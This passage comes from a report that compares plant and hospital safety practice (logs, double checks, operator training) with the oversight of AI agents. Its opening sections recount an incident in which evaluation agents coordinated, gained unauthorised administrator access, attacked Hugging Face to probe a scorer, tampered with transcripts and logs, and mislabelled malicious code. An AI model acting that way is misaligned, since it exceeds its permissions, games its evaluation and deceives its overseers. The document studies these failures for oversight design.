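The records contained several signs of trouble but were less useful as an early warning. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for each other. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were doing this again, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, preserved its storage and made repairs, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

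Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI admits that some of them could have prompted an earlier response, and says its incident response leaders did not realise that the agents' messages mattered. At Buncefield, too, the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was sticking.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement, made after it knew what to look for.

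### Reading 70,000 messages

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company recovered from logs in a computing environment the attackers had used. From these actions, Hugging Face inferred that the attackers wanted to steal the solutions to their test.

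Outside investigators had more evidence and reached a different conclusion about the agents' motive. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR published on 26 August 2026. They had a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. They concluded that the agents were less interested in stealing answers than in how the test's scorer worked.

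The agents' reasoning made it possible to distinguish breaking in to steal answers from breaking in to study a scorer, which can leave similar actions in a log. The reasoning is also fairly good evidence that agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" and continued anyway, and a model has no obvious reason to invent such an admission. The absence of incriminating reasoning is much weaker evidence that an agent meant no harm. METR found few signs that agents wanted to hide from people, but warned that its searches could have missed stronger ones.

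The agents' reasoning was not a reliable account of how the test worked. They assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they put a lot of effort into tampering with the transcripts, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A transcript of just one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, all 1,300 would take more than 30 years of full-time work. By comparison, one person could read Milford Haven's last 275 alarms in an afternoon.

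The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third did not make clear that an attacking agent had been deceptive in labelling a malicious code change "isolated diagnostics". METR didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. Using the same model to attack and to investigate creates a risk of common-cause failure.

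### Gaps in the agents' records

METR checked whether its data was complete by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because some of their transcripts had gaps, the investigators could see only a little over 90% of it. The check is similar to comparing a tank's flow with its level, since both compare two records that should agree.

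Other parts of the record fell well short of a plant's:

- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR worked these out itself and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. One apparent case of tampering seemed to come before the message board existed, which METR put down to a probable error in the data or its own analysis.
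- Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended them, but doesn't know what it was. A plant's history would normally show what had caused a shutdown on that scale.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that agents had created by tampering with their tool calls. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.
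- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages in any important way, but couldn't exclude it.

The two reports appear to disagree about the tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, while METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if the monitors use a different log, but neither report explains the difference.

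The terms of the investigation also limited what METR could find out and publish. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report points out. The investigators couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR also admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when it negotiated the wording, but says it stands by its findings.

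Regulators could investigate Buncefield without the companies' permission. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents, with access to training data and the models involved. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

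### Protected logs for a database migration

The plant rules about who keeps the record carry over to AI fairly easily. The water company that has an agent move 100,000 customer accounts could have the database, rather than the agent, log every command. The agent would have its own login, so nobody could confuse its commands with another program's. The database would send a copy of each entry to separate storage that the agent couldn't write to, and every system would use the same clock. To find out how many batches the agent had moved, staff would count them in the database's log instead of asking the agent.

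Separate storage also protects the record from honest mistakes. *Agent Safety* gives the example of an agent that is asked to clean up old files and deletes part of an audit trail that the state regulator requires the utility to keep for five years.

A plant's history is easy to check because it includes a small set of physical measurements, and an equivalent set is harder to create for an AI agent. The change in a tank's level, for example, has to match what flowed in and out. But a log entry showing that an agent sent a file to an outside address could mean theft or a routine backup, even if the entry is protected from tampering. Telling which it was requires knowing what was in the file and what the user had asked for.

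Some tasks do have totals that must balance. During the migration, the accounts in the old and new tables should add up to 100,000, so an automatic count would reveal a lost account whatever the agent reported. But the count would not have revealed that the agent was garbling addresses, because that left the total unchanged.

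## Two-person overrides: does a second approval add protection?

The water company's log would show that an agent had garbled customers' addresses, but only after it had done so. For a few risky changes, plant managers want a second person to check the change beforehand.

Industrial plants require two people for some actions, such as bypassing a safeguard. A technician who wants to take a tank's high-level sensor out of service has to get someone with the right authority to agree. Critical changes to process settings are another example. *Agent Safety* mentions two-key systems for overriding chemical-feed setpoints and a witness's signature for changes to the backwash schedule, the timetable for cleaning filters. Plants also use permits to work for jobs like welding near a fuel tank. The person in charge of the area confirms that the equipment is isolated and issues the permit, and the person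 doing the job signs to accept the precautions.

A second approval can catch a mistake or stop one person from acting alone. The second operator can catch a wrong chlorine dose only by knowing how to work out the right one and actually doing so. To stop a disgruntled employee from overdosing the water, it matters more that the pump rejects the change unless someone else approves it with their own key or password. If the whole shift shares one password, that employee can enter both approvals, even if every colleague would have recognized the dose as wrong.

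Hospitals use double checks for both purposes. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 97% of the hospitals that answered required a double check for injected chemotherapy, where a wrong dose can kill. According to the survey, UK law requires double checks for controlled drugs such as morphine. Staff can get the dose of these drugs wrong, but they might also steal them.

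### What a second check is worth

A second operator is more likely than average to miss an error that the first has missed. If each operator misses a wrong setpoint one time in 100, both will therefore miss it more often than the one time in 10,000 found by multiplying the two rates. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann warned against this calculation in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983).

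Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that the handbook's formulas for this all have the same form:

chance that the second person misses an error the first has missed = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

Here *k* is the chance that the second person would miss the error if the two were independent, and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The handbook uses five values of *a*. In the table, *k* is 0.01 and the first person is also assumed to miss one error in 100.

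| Dependence | *a* | Handbook formula | Second person misses it too | Both miss it | Second check cuts missed errors by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *k* | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 17 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 7 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Even low dependence makes a double miss six times as likely as it would be if the two people worked independently. Choosing a better second person doesn't help much. At moderate dependence, someone who would miss one error in 1,000 when working independently still misses 14% of the errors that get past the first person, compared with 15% for the second person in the table. The shared level sensor on the example tank limited the other safeguards in the same way.

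A 1980 draft of the handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls full independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". Dependence rises when the two have similar training, status and responsibilities, or when they work close together in time and place. The draft gives the example of a man checking his own tax return. Dependence is high if he adds up a column from the top again, and low if he adds it from the bottom. If he redoes the sum a day later without looking at the first attempt, his arithmetic is practically independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, he will probably misread it the same way the next day. A check that is nearly independent for slips in arithmetic can therefore be almost useless for catching misunderstandings.

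Shared equipment can have the same effect. In another of the draft's examples, a technician sets up test equipment wrongly one time in 100 and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. If the chance of error were one in 100 for each instrument independently, all three would be wrong one time in a million. The draft puts the figure at one in 1,000, because one time in ten the technician doesn't get suspicious when the second instrument also seems to need adjusting. A colleague who checked the work with the same faulty equipment would see the same readings.

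The exact values of *a* are less trustworthy than the general idea. Swain and Guttmann tried setting low dependence at about a quarter, but dropped that value because its results were too far from those for zero dependence. They called the new values interim. According to Yang and Park, the values have no documented technical basis, and analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from data on student operators starting up a simulated nuclear plant. Across eight pairs of steps, their estimates ran from 0.2 to 1. Each pair had data from only 12 to 16 students, of whom one or two failed both steps, and the same student did both steps. The results suggest that dependence varies a lot, but they are weak evidence about one person checking another. The NRC has since developed a more detailed model of how a first failure changes the conditions for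 later actions.

### Nurses who check each other

Medication safety has better evidence on two-person checks. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double checks but rarely did them independently, according to IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors*, which reprints part of the study's abstract. Most were "primed" checks, in which one nurse shared information that could influence the other. Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with one nurse checking alone. Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

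Double checks looked more useful when they were optional. Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports that where the rules didn't require a double check, errors were fewer and less serious when nurses did one anyway. Perhaps people take a check more seriously when a colleague asks for it. But the study didn't assign checks at random, so the nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with.

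*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If the first nurses were equally careful in both arrangements, the second nurses missed about 71% of the errors that reached them. That is worse than the handbook's figure for high dependence. One explanation is that double-checking spreads responsibility, so each nurse relies a little on the other.

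Errors are even harder to catch in emergencies. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019), Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues filmed 15 teams of two doctors and two nurses treating a mannequin. Of 180 doses, 52 contained errors, and staff noticed only two of these afterwards. In the most severe case, a nurse read the dose from the line above, which was for a different drug, and the patient got ten times the intended amount of a sedative. The study counted only errors that reached the patient, so it doesn't show how many a second person had caught beforehand.

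Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found too little evidence that two checkers are better than one. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from primed ones. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American charity, agrees that good studies are scarce, but its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* still recommends using independent double checks judiciously. The two positions are compatible because most of the studies didn't establish whether the checks were independent.

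The practical difficulty is getting people to check independently at all. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles, and points out that a completed form doesn't prove that anyone checked independently.

### Who is the second person at an approval prompt?

An approval prompt involves only one human, so it matches a plant's two-key rule only if the agent counts as the other person.

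That is a reasonable way to count for catching the agent's mistakes, because the agent proposes a command and the user checks it. The check is usually primed, since the user sees the agent's command, and often its explanation, before forming a view. The testers in Anthropic's study let through 86% of planted dangerous commands, which is worse than the handbook's figure for high dependence.

An approval prompt stops the agent from acting alone, but it doesn't protect against the user's own mistakes or misconduct. If a manager asks an agent to delete the 2024 reports but meant the 2023 ones, the agent prepares the command and the manager approves it. A manager who wants to destroy evidence approves it too.

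For a real two-person rule on the agent's chlorine proposals, a water works could have the supervisor check the flow and chlorine readings and write down a setpoint before seeing the agent's number. The control system would accept the change only if the two figures were close. This would take the supervisor longer than pressing "yes", so an expiry time for proposals would matter even more. If the right dose follows from a formula, an ordinary program can do the same check in a fraction of a second.

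Few of an agent's actions could justify that much attention. At the nurses' 6.4 minutes each, double-checking 100,000 actions a day would take more than 1,300 people working eight-hour shifts. A company would have to reserve the rule for changes that are rare and hard to undo.

### Access to a model's weights

Copying a model's weights is one of those actions. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among the security measures it introduced in May 2025.

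Under a two-person rule, an engineer who needs a model's weights states a reason, and the storage system refuses access until a second authorised person approves. The approval can cover one task and expire after a few hours. The main aim is to stop a dishonest employee, or an intruder with one stolen password, from taking the weights alone.

A rule against acting alone depends on the second person reading the request, because a thief can succeed with the help of a colleague who approves requests out of habit. If one employee in 1,000 were willing to steal the weights, a random pair would both be willing only one time in a million. But if colleagues approve half of all plausible requests without reading them, the rule only halves the risk, and it does less if the thief can ask several people. The fear of an awkward question may still deter some thieves.

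Agents complicate two-person approval. Suppose one agent works under an engineer's login and another handles approvals under a colleague's. The storage system would count them as two authorised parties, but both may be copies of one model, and the same malicious web page could mislead both. Requiring the colleague to approve with a physical security key would at least involve a human in the approval.

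### Code review when output doubles

Most software companies already have a two-person rule in the form of code review. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague looks at it before it joins the shared code. The colleague may catch a bug, and where the system enforces the review, no developer can add a back door alone.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with AI's help. The company met the target in the tenth month. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

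The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled on average.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

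The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. For every 1,000 changes the company used to make, about 110 had no human review. It now makes about 3,100 in the same time, and about 990 have none. The number of changes without human review therefore grew ninefold, while the share with human review fell by 21 percentage points.

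This didn't obviously damage the code. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a rough sign of mistakes, fell slightly. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the mistakes people used to catch, or the silent approvals had never caught much. He and colleagues note that reversals miss many defects, and that this was one company with generous AI budgets. Reversals also provide almost no evidence about whether one person could act alone, because nobody reverses a back door they haven't noticed.

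Reviewers did scrutinize AI-written code, but the main problem was the volume of code to review. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public AI code from 224 organisations. Pull requests with traces of AI were less likely than others to be reviewed by a second human, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. AI may also have made it less clear who the first person is. If a developer submits an agent's code without reading it, the colleague who reviews it is the first human check, and if that colleague approves it without comment, possibly nobody has read the code.

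### A second model as the second person

Companies are already using AI reviewers to deal with the backlog. Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up. That may be because the most overloaded teams were the most likely to adopt it.

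A second copy of the same model is a poor checker by the NRC draft's criteria. It has the same training, and if it also reads the agent's explanation, that primes its check. A model from another developer may share fewer faults, though not necessarily few enough. Changing the task may help more, as adding the column from the bottom did. For example, the reviewer could see the user's request and the existing code, write its own tests, and only then look at the agent's change.

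Ambiguous requests are still a problem. If a manager asks for "last year's reports" in January and means the financial year, two models may well make the same wrong guess, even if different developers trained them. It is best to ask the manager which year they meant.

A company could measure the dependence instead of guessing, by using Yang and Park's method on its own models. The figures here are invented. A reviewing model misses 10% of a varied set of known bugs, so *k* is 0.1. Engineers then collect 100 bugs that the coding agent made and failed to notice, and the reviewer misses 40 of them:

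*a* = (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.33

That falls between moderate and high dependence. The two sets of bugs would have to be about equally difficult, because otherwise hard bugs would look like shared blind spots.

People can also miss what a model misses. For the testers and the guard model in Anthropic's study, the same formula gives an *a* of about 0.6. This figure is imprecise because the testers caught only six of the commands that the guard missed. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and models.

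Whether a model can stop a person from acting alone depends on who controls the model. A developer who can edit the reviewing model's instructions can tell it to approve a particular change, and so controls both approvals. The problem is most serious where people no longer take part in review. *Level Up!* quotes a rule from the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In a company that works this way, editing those instructions amounts to bypassing an interlock and should need a second person's agreement, even if no other change does. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem for biometric matches by requiring two people.

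## Operator qualification: can people be trained to supervise AI?

A two-person rule works only if both people can recognise a bad change. Plants try to ensure this by making operators qualify before they run anything. The EU's AI Act will likewise require competence from the people assigned to monitor AI systems and intervene in them. The AI agent can also be compared to a trainee operator.

### How plant operators qualify

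*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the main American rule, applies to sites that hold dangerous chemicals above set quantities. It is published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Before operators start on a newly assigned process, employers must train them in how it works, its hazards, the written operating procedures and emergency shutdown. Employers must provide refresher training at least every three years. They must also make sure that each operator understood the training and record how they checked, so an attendance sheet isn't enough.

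A site that changes its chemicals, equipment or procedures has to train the affected staff before it starts up the changed part of the process. The exception is a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the old valve's specification.

The rule lets employers decide how to test their operators. Water operators in the United States also need a certificate from their state. The Environmental Protection Agency published nine minimum standards for these schemes in 1999 and withholds 20% of a federal drinking-water grant from any state without a scheme, according to its *About Operator Certification*. WaterWorld's *EPA Publishes Final Guidelines for Operator Certification* explains that states classify water systems by their potential risk to health, which depends on factors such as size, complexity and water source. Each class has its own requirements for getting and renewing a certificate.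 Operators must pass an exam in the skills, knowledge and judgement their class requires, according to the Environmental Finance Center Network.

According to the State of Oregon's *Drinking Water Operator Certification*, the state gives a water treatment plant points for each process it uses and classifies the plant by the total. Experience at a plant counts only towards exams up to one class above that plant's, so an operator can't qualify for the highest exam by working only at a simple plant. Massachusetts gives an operator-in-training licence to people who lack some of the education, experience or training needed for a full one.

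A state certificate doesn't cover all the equipment at a particular works, so the employer has to teach the rest. Some events are too rare or dangerous to practise on the real plant, but operators can practise them on a simulator, a copy of the control screens connected to a computer model of the process. An instructor can make a simulated gauge stick or a pump fail, and the operators can make mistakes without hurting anyone.

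### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. For about three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower without letting any out. The tower flooded, and the liquid burst from a vent stack and exploded. Fifteen workers died and 180 people were injured, many of them in or near work trailers beside the stack, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*.

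The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's full report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), lists inadequate training among many causes. BP had cut the refinery's central training department from 28 people to 8. Operators had no simulator for practising start-ups, which are among a refinery's most dangerous operations. One operator was running three units from the control board, although an earlier assessment had recommended an extra person whenever this unit started up. An experienced supervisor left during the morning, and nobody with similar experience took over.

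According to Brazier's (2007) summary of the findings, the operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row and were sleeping about five hours a night. The previous shift had not recorded which start-up steps it had completed, and BP had no requirements for shift handovers.

*Was Fatigue a Root Cause of BP Texas City Explosion?* (Paradies, 2007) quotes the board's warning that tired people can fixate on one reading and ignore the rest. At Texas City that reading was the liquid level, which appeared to be falling while the tower filled. A well-trained operator might have compared the flow into the tower with the flow out. But the screen made that comparison hard, and several instruments had failed, so training alone might not have prevented the accident.

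Wilkins's *In a Crisis, Are Machines Better than Humans?* quotes a different incident report, which blamed absent supervisors and staff who didn't follow procedures. According to Wilkins, the report recommended changes to the procedures but no additional training. The Chemical Safety Board's account is more convincing. The board found that the written procedures didn't reflect how people worked, so new operators could have learned the wrong method from experienced colleagues.

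### Bainbridge's ironies

The Texas City operators at least did some of the work by hand. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, wrote about operators who no longer do. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

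Taking over is harder than normal running, because something has already gone wrong. It also needs skills that fade without practice. On the chlorine dosing pump, for example, an operator who changes the dose has to wait for the treated water to reach the analyser. Someone who does this every day knows how long to wait, but an operator who hasn't done it for a year may see no change, raise the dose again and overshoot.

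Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm during an emergency doesn't have that time. Having operators watch the automation continuously isn't a good solution, because people struggle to pay attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Making them write down readings doesn't help much, since they can copy numbers without thinking about them.

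A lack of manual skill may not show up for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand and keep some of that skill. Their successors never had it. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training, because it gives people the fewest chances to practise.

She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or using a simulator where that isn't possible. The proposal that chemical plants show they can run for 72 hours without AI is a larger version of the same idea. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to cover general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses.

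Wilkins uses Qantas Flight 32 to show how much this kind of skill can matter. In 2010 an engine on the Airbus A380 blew apart, and the pilots received 54 alarm messages on a screen that could show only ten at a time. The five experienced pilots on board, including three captains on check flights, needed 50 minutes to work out the state of the aircraft, but they landed safely. An ordinary crew would have had fewer people to share the work, so the case also shows how much help even skilled people can need.

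### Doctors who worked with AI

Bainbridge based her argument mostly on experience and earlier research into automation. More recently, researchers have measured what happens to doctors who use AI.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. The centres then did examinations with or without the AI depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

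| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than before, a drop of six percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the drop is probably real but could be small.

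It is less clear that lost skill caused the decline. The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 74% more examinations in the second period, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Doctors also found fewer adenomas with the AI than they had before it arrived (last row of the table), which is evidence against a simple loss of skill. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose much skill, though they may have become less attentive.

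Over-trust is easier to test because researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays for signs of cancer and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions, which were for practice, were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

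| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Almost one suggestion in three was wrong, so participants had plenty of chances to become suspicious. The test was small and involved no real patients. People may take more care at work, or less, since a useful AI makes far fewer mistakes and gives them less reason to check.

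### Practising on the machine's mistakes

One way to reduce over-trust is to let people see the machine fail during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried this in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, with 24 people running a simulated process plant while a computer aid diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. The researchers told some participants that the aid could be wrong, and let others experience wrong diagnoses during training.

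Participants who had seen the aid fail checked more of the plant data before following its advice. The experiment was small and the aid was conventional software, so it gives only modest support for letting trainees see AI fail. The evidence that this training makes people check more is also stronger than the evidence that it helps them catch more errors. Still, the experiment suggests that a warning in a training slide isn't enough.

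An overseer's exam could work similarly. The water company could plant 20 mistakes among 200 of its agent's past database changes and ask candidates to find the mistakes. The company would also have to count false alarms, or a candidate could pass by rejecting everything. In Anthropic's test with swapped prompts, testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so a candidate who will work eight-hour shifts should face some of the planted mistakes in the seventh hour.

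### What an overseer's job looks like

An exam for people who supervise AI has to be based on a description of their job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed one in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity, which means that an organisation has to assign someone to do it and train them. They describe its purpose as making harm less likely or less severe, and they want organisations to judge it by whether it does.

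They divide oversight into three levels and illustrate them with air traffic control. In their example, AI predicts where aircraft will go, warns of collisions and suggests how to avoid them.

| Level | Who does it | What they need to know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their shift supervisors | Traffic patterns, aircraft, weather and local airspace | Override the AI, switch off a faulty system, move work between people |
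| Systemic | Experienced controllers with technical training, safety engineers and AI developers | How the AI and its software work, as well as air traffic | Trace the causes of errors, then retrain or redesign the system |
| Compliance | Compliance officers and auditors | Regulations and safety standards | Demand evidence, order corrections, suspend systems or people |

An air traffic controller who receives a suggestion from the AI can accept it, change it or ignore it. They can also check with the pilot or a supervisor, or switch off part of the AI for a while and use manual procedures. Many organisations have a basic backup that does just enough to land every aircraft if the main systems become unusable. These arrangements are much more specific than the AI Act's requirement for competence, training and authority, because they give each overseer something to watch, a list of possible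 actions and someone to call.

The example is less specific about training. Controllers have "some training" on the AI, including its known limitations, but Gaube and colleagues don't say how long it should last or how to test it. They also write that the AI saves controllers from working out flight paths in their heads, which is the kind of practice Bainbridge thought people needed in order to take over. Gaube and colleagues recognise this problem in general, and call for organisations to invest in maintaining overseers' skills.

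Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for four uses of AI. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This finding is useful, but it doesn't show that overseers in such a scheme catch more errors.

Training can't make up for a badly designed job either. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people to check an AI that graded student tests. The participants knew the subject well but had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted a clearer role and more information about how the AI reached its decisions. The researchers collected the participants' views and designs for better screens, but didn't test whether those designs would help them find more errors.

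Faas and colleagues also list four things an overseer needs, drawn from earlier research: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own behaviour, and the motivation to do the job properly. A certificate mostly covers knowledge. The operators at Texas City were exhausted, so they would have had too little control over their own behaviour, whatever certificates they held. An overseer who faces a thousand alarms a day has much the same problem.

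### Certificates and model updates

A plant's hazard analysis and written procedures provide much of what its operators have to learn. The US rule requires the procedures to include the safe operating limits, what happens outside them and how to return to them. A course for AI overseers would need an equivalent list of the ways the system fails, the signs of each failure and how to respond.

*Agent Safety* describes eight kinds of mishap, from destructive commands to runaway costs, which would make a reasonable first lesson. But it doesn't report how common each one is, and many failures depend on the system. The AI in the air traffic example may avoid one collision by creating another, while a billing agent may garble an address. A general course could therefore cover problems such as prompt injection and over-trust, and each organisation would have to teach the failures specific to its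 system, much as a water works trains operators on its own equipment.

Overseers also need to know the work itself. In *Building The Augmented Operator*, Newton (2026) urges water utilities to train their operators to question a model's outputs. An operator who knows what chlorine reading to expect and can take a sample by hand can do this much more easily than an overseer who watches agents in a dozen departments.

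Model updates can make an overseer's training out of date, a problem that most plant equipment doesn't create. If a supplier replaces its model every three months, an overseer who trains every three years will supervise 12 models on one certificate. A new model is rarely a replacement in kind, even if it does the same job better on average. It may stop making the mistakes that overseers have learned to look for and start making others. Under the plant rule, overseers would need training on a change like this before the new model started work.

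Full retraining every three months would be expensive. Airlines handle a milder version of this problem, pilots moving between variants of an aircraft, with short courses on the differences. The water company could run the old and new models on the same past tasks, show its overseers where the results differ, and test the overseers on a few of the new mistakes. This would take perhaps half a day per update, but it would work only if the supplier announced the update and let customers keep the old model until they were ready.

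### The agent as apprentice

*Agent Safety* treats the agent as the trainee. The supervisor approves every action at first, then makes only random spot checks by the hundredth task of the same type, provided the agent has shown "boring competence" on tasks where mistakes are recoverable.

The guide also warns of "trust scope creep". A utility lets a new operator do the morning rounds, then log the readings, then submit the daily report, and finally file it with the state. Each step looks small, but by the end a wrong calculation can reach the regulator as proof of compliance, even though nobody decided to trust the operator with that much.

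The apprentice model is sensible for routine tasks, where mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. It is less useful for estimating the risk of a serious mistake. An agent that has done 100 tasks without an error could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 checked, error-free tasks. Under the guide's own schedule, the person would have moved to spot checks long before then.

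Rare conditions are an even bigger problem. Suppose one task in 200 involves something unusual, such as a laboratory export in different units. There is about a 61% chance that 100 tasks include no such case, so the agent would probably reach the lowest level of supervision without encountering one.

The guide's main example, a monthly compliance report, shows another difficulty. The agent would take more than eight years to write a hundred of them. If the supplier changed the model every three months, each model would write only three reports before being replaced. The utility could carry the old model's record over to the new one, but that would be like giving a new operator a colleague's licence.

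Human apprentices don't see many rare events either, which is why water operators need to pass an exam as well as gain experience. An agent can sit a much longer exam than a person. The utility could write a program to produce 3,000 test exports with known answers, including hundreds with wrong units, missing days or duplicate samples, and run the agent on all of them overnight. The utility could repeat the exam after every update. The exam has the same limits as simulators and honeypot tests, because it can't include problems nobody has thought of and a capable model may recognise that it is a test.

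A rule like Oregon's could help limit scope creep. An agent with a good record of drafting reports might be allowed to take the exam for the next level of task, such as checking readings for missing data, but not the exams for filing reports or proposing chlorine doses. A named person would have to approve each step, so the utility couldn't expand the agent's role without someone deciding to.

The two uses of the comparison also conflict. As the agent earns trust, its supervisor does less of the work and gets less practice at spotting mistakes. By the hundredth task, spot checks may be the only practice left. For every sixth compliance report, the utility could have the operator and the agent each write the report independently. This would keep the operator in practice, and comparing the two versions might reveal errors that a spot check would miss.
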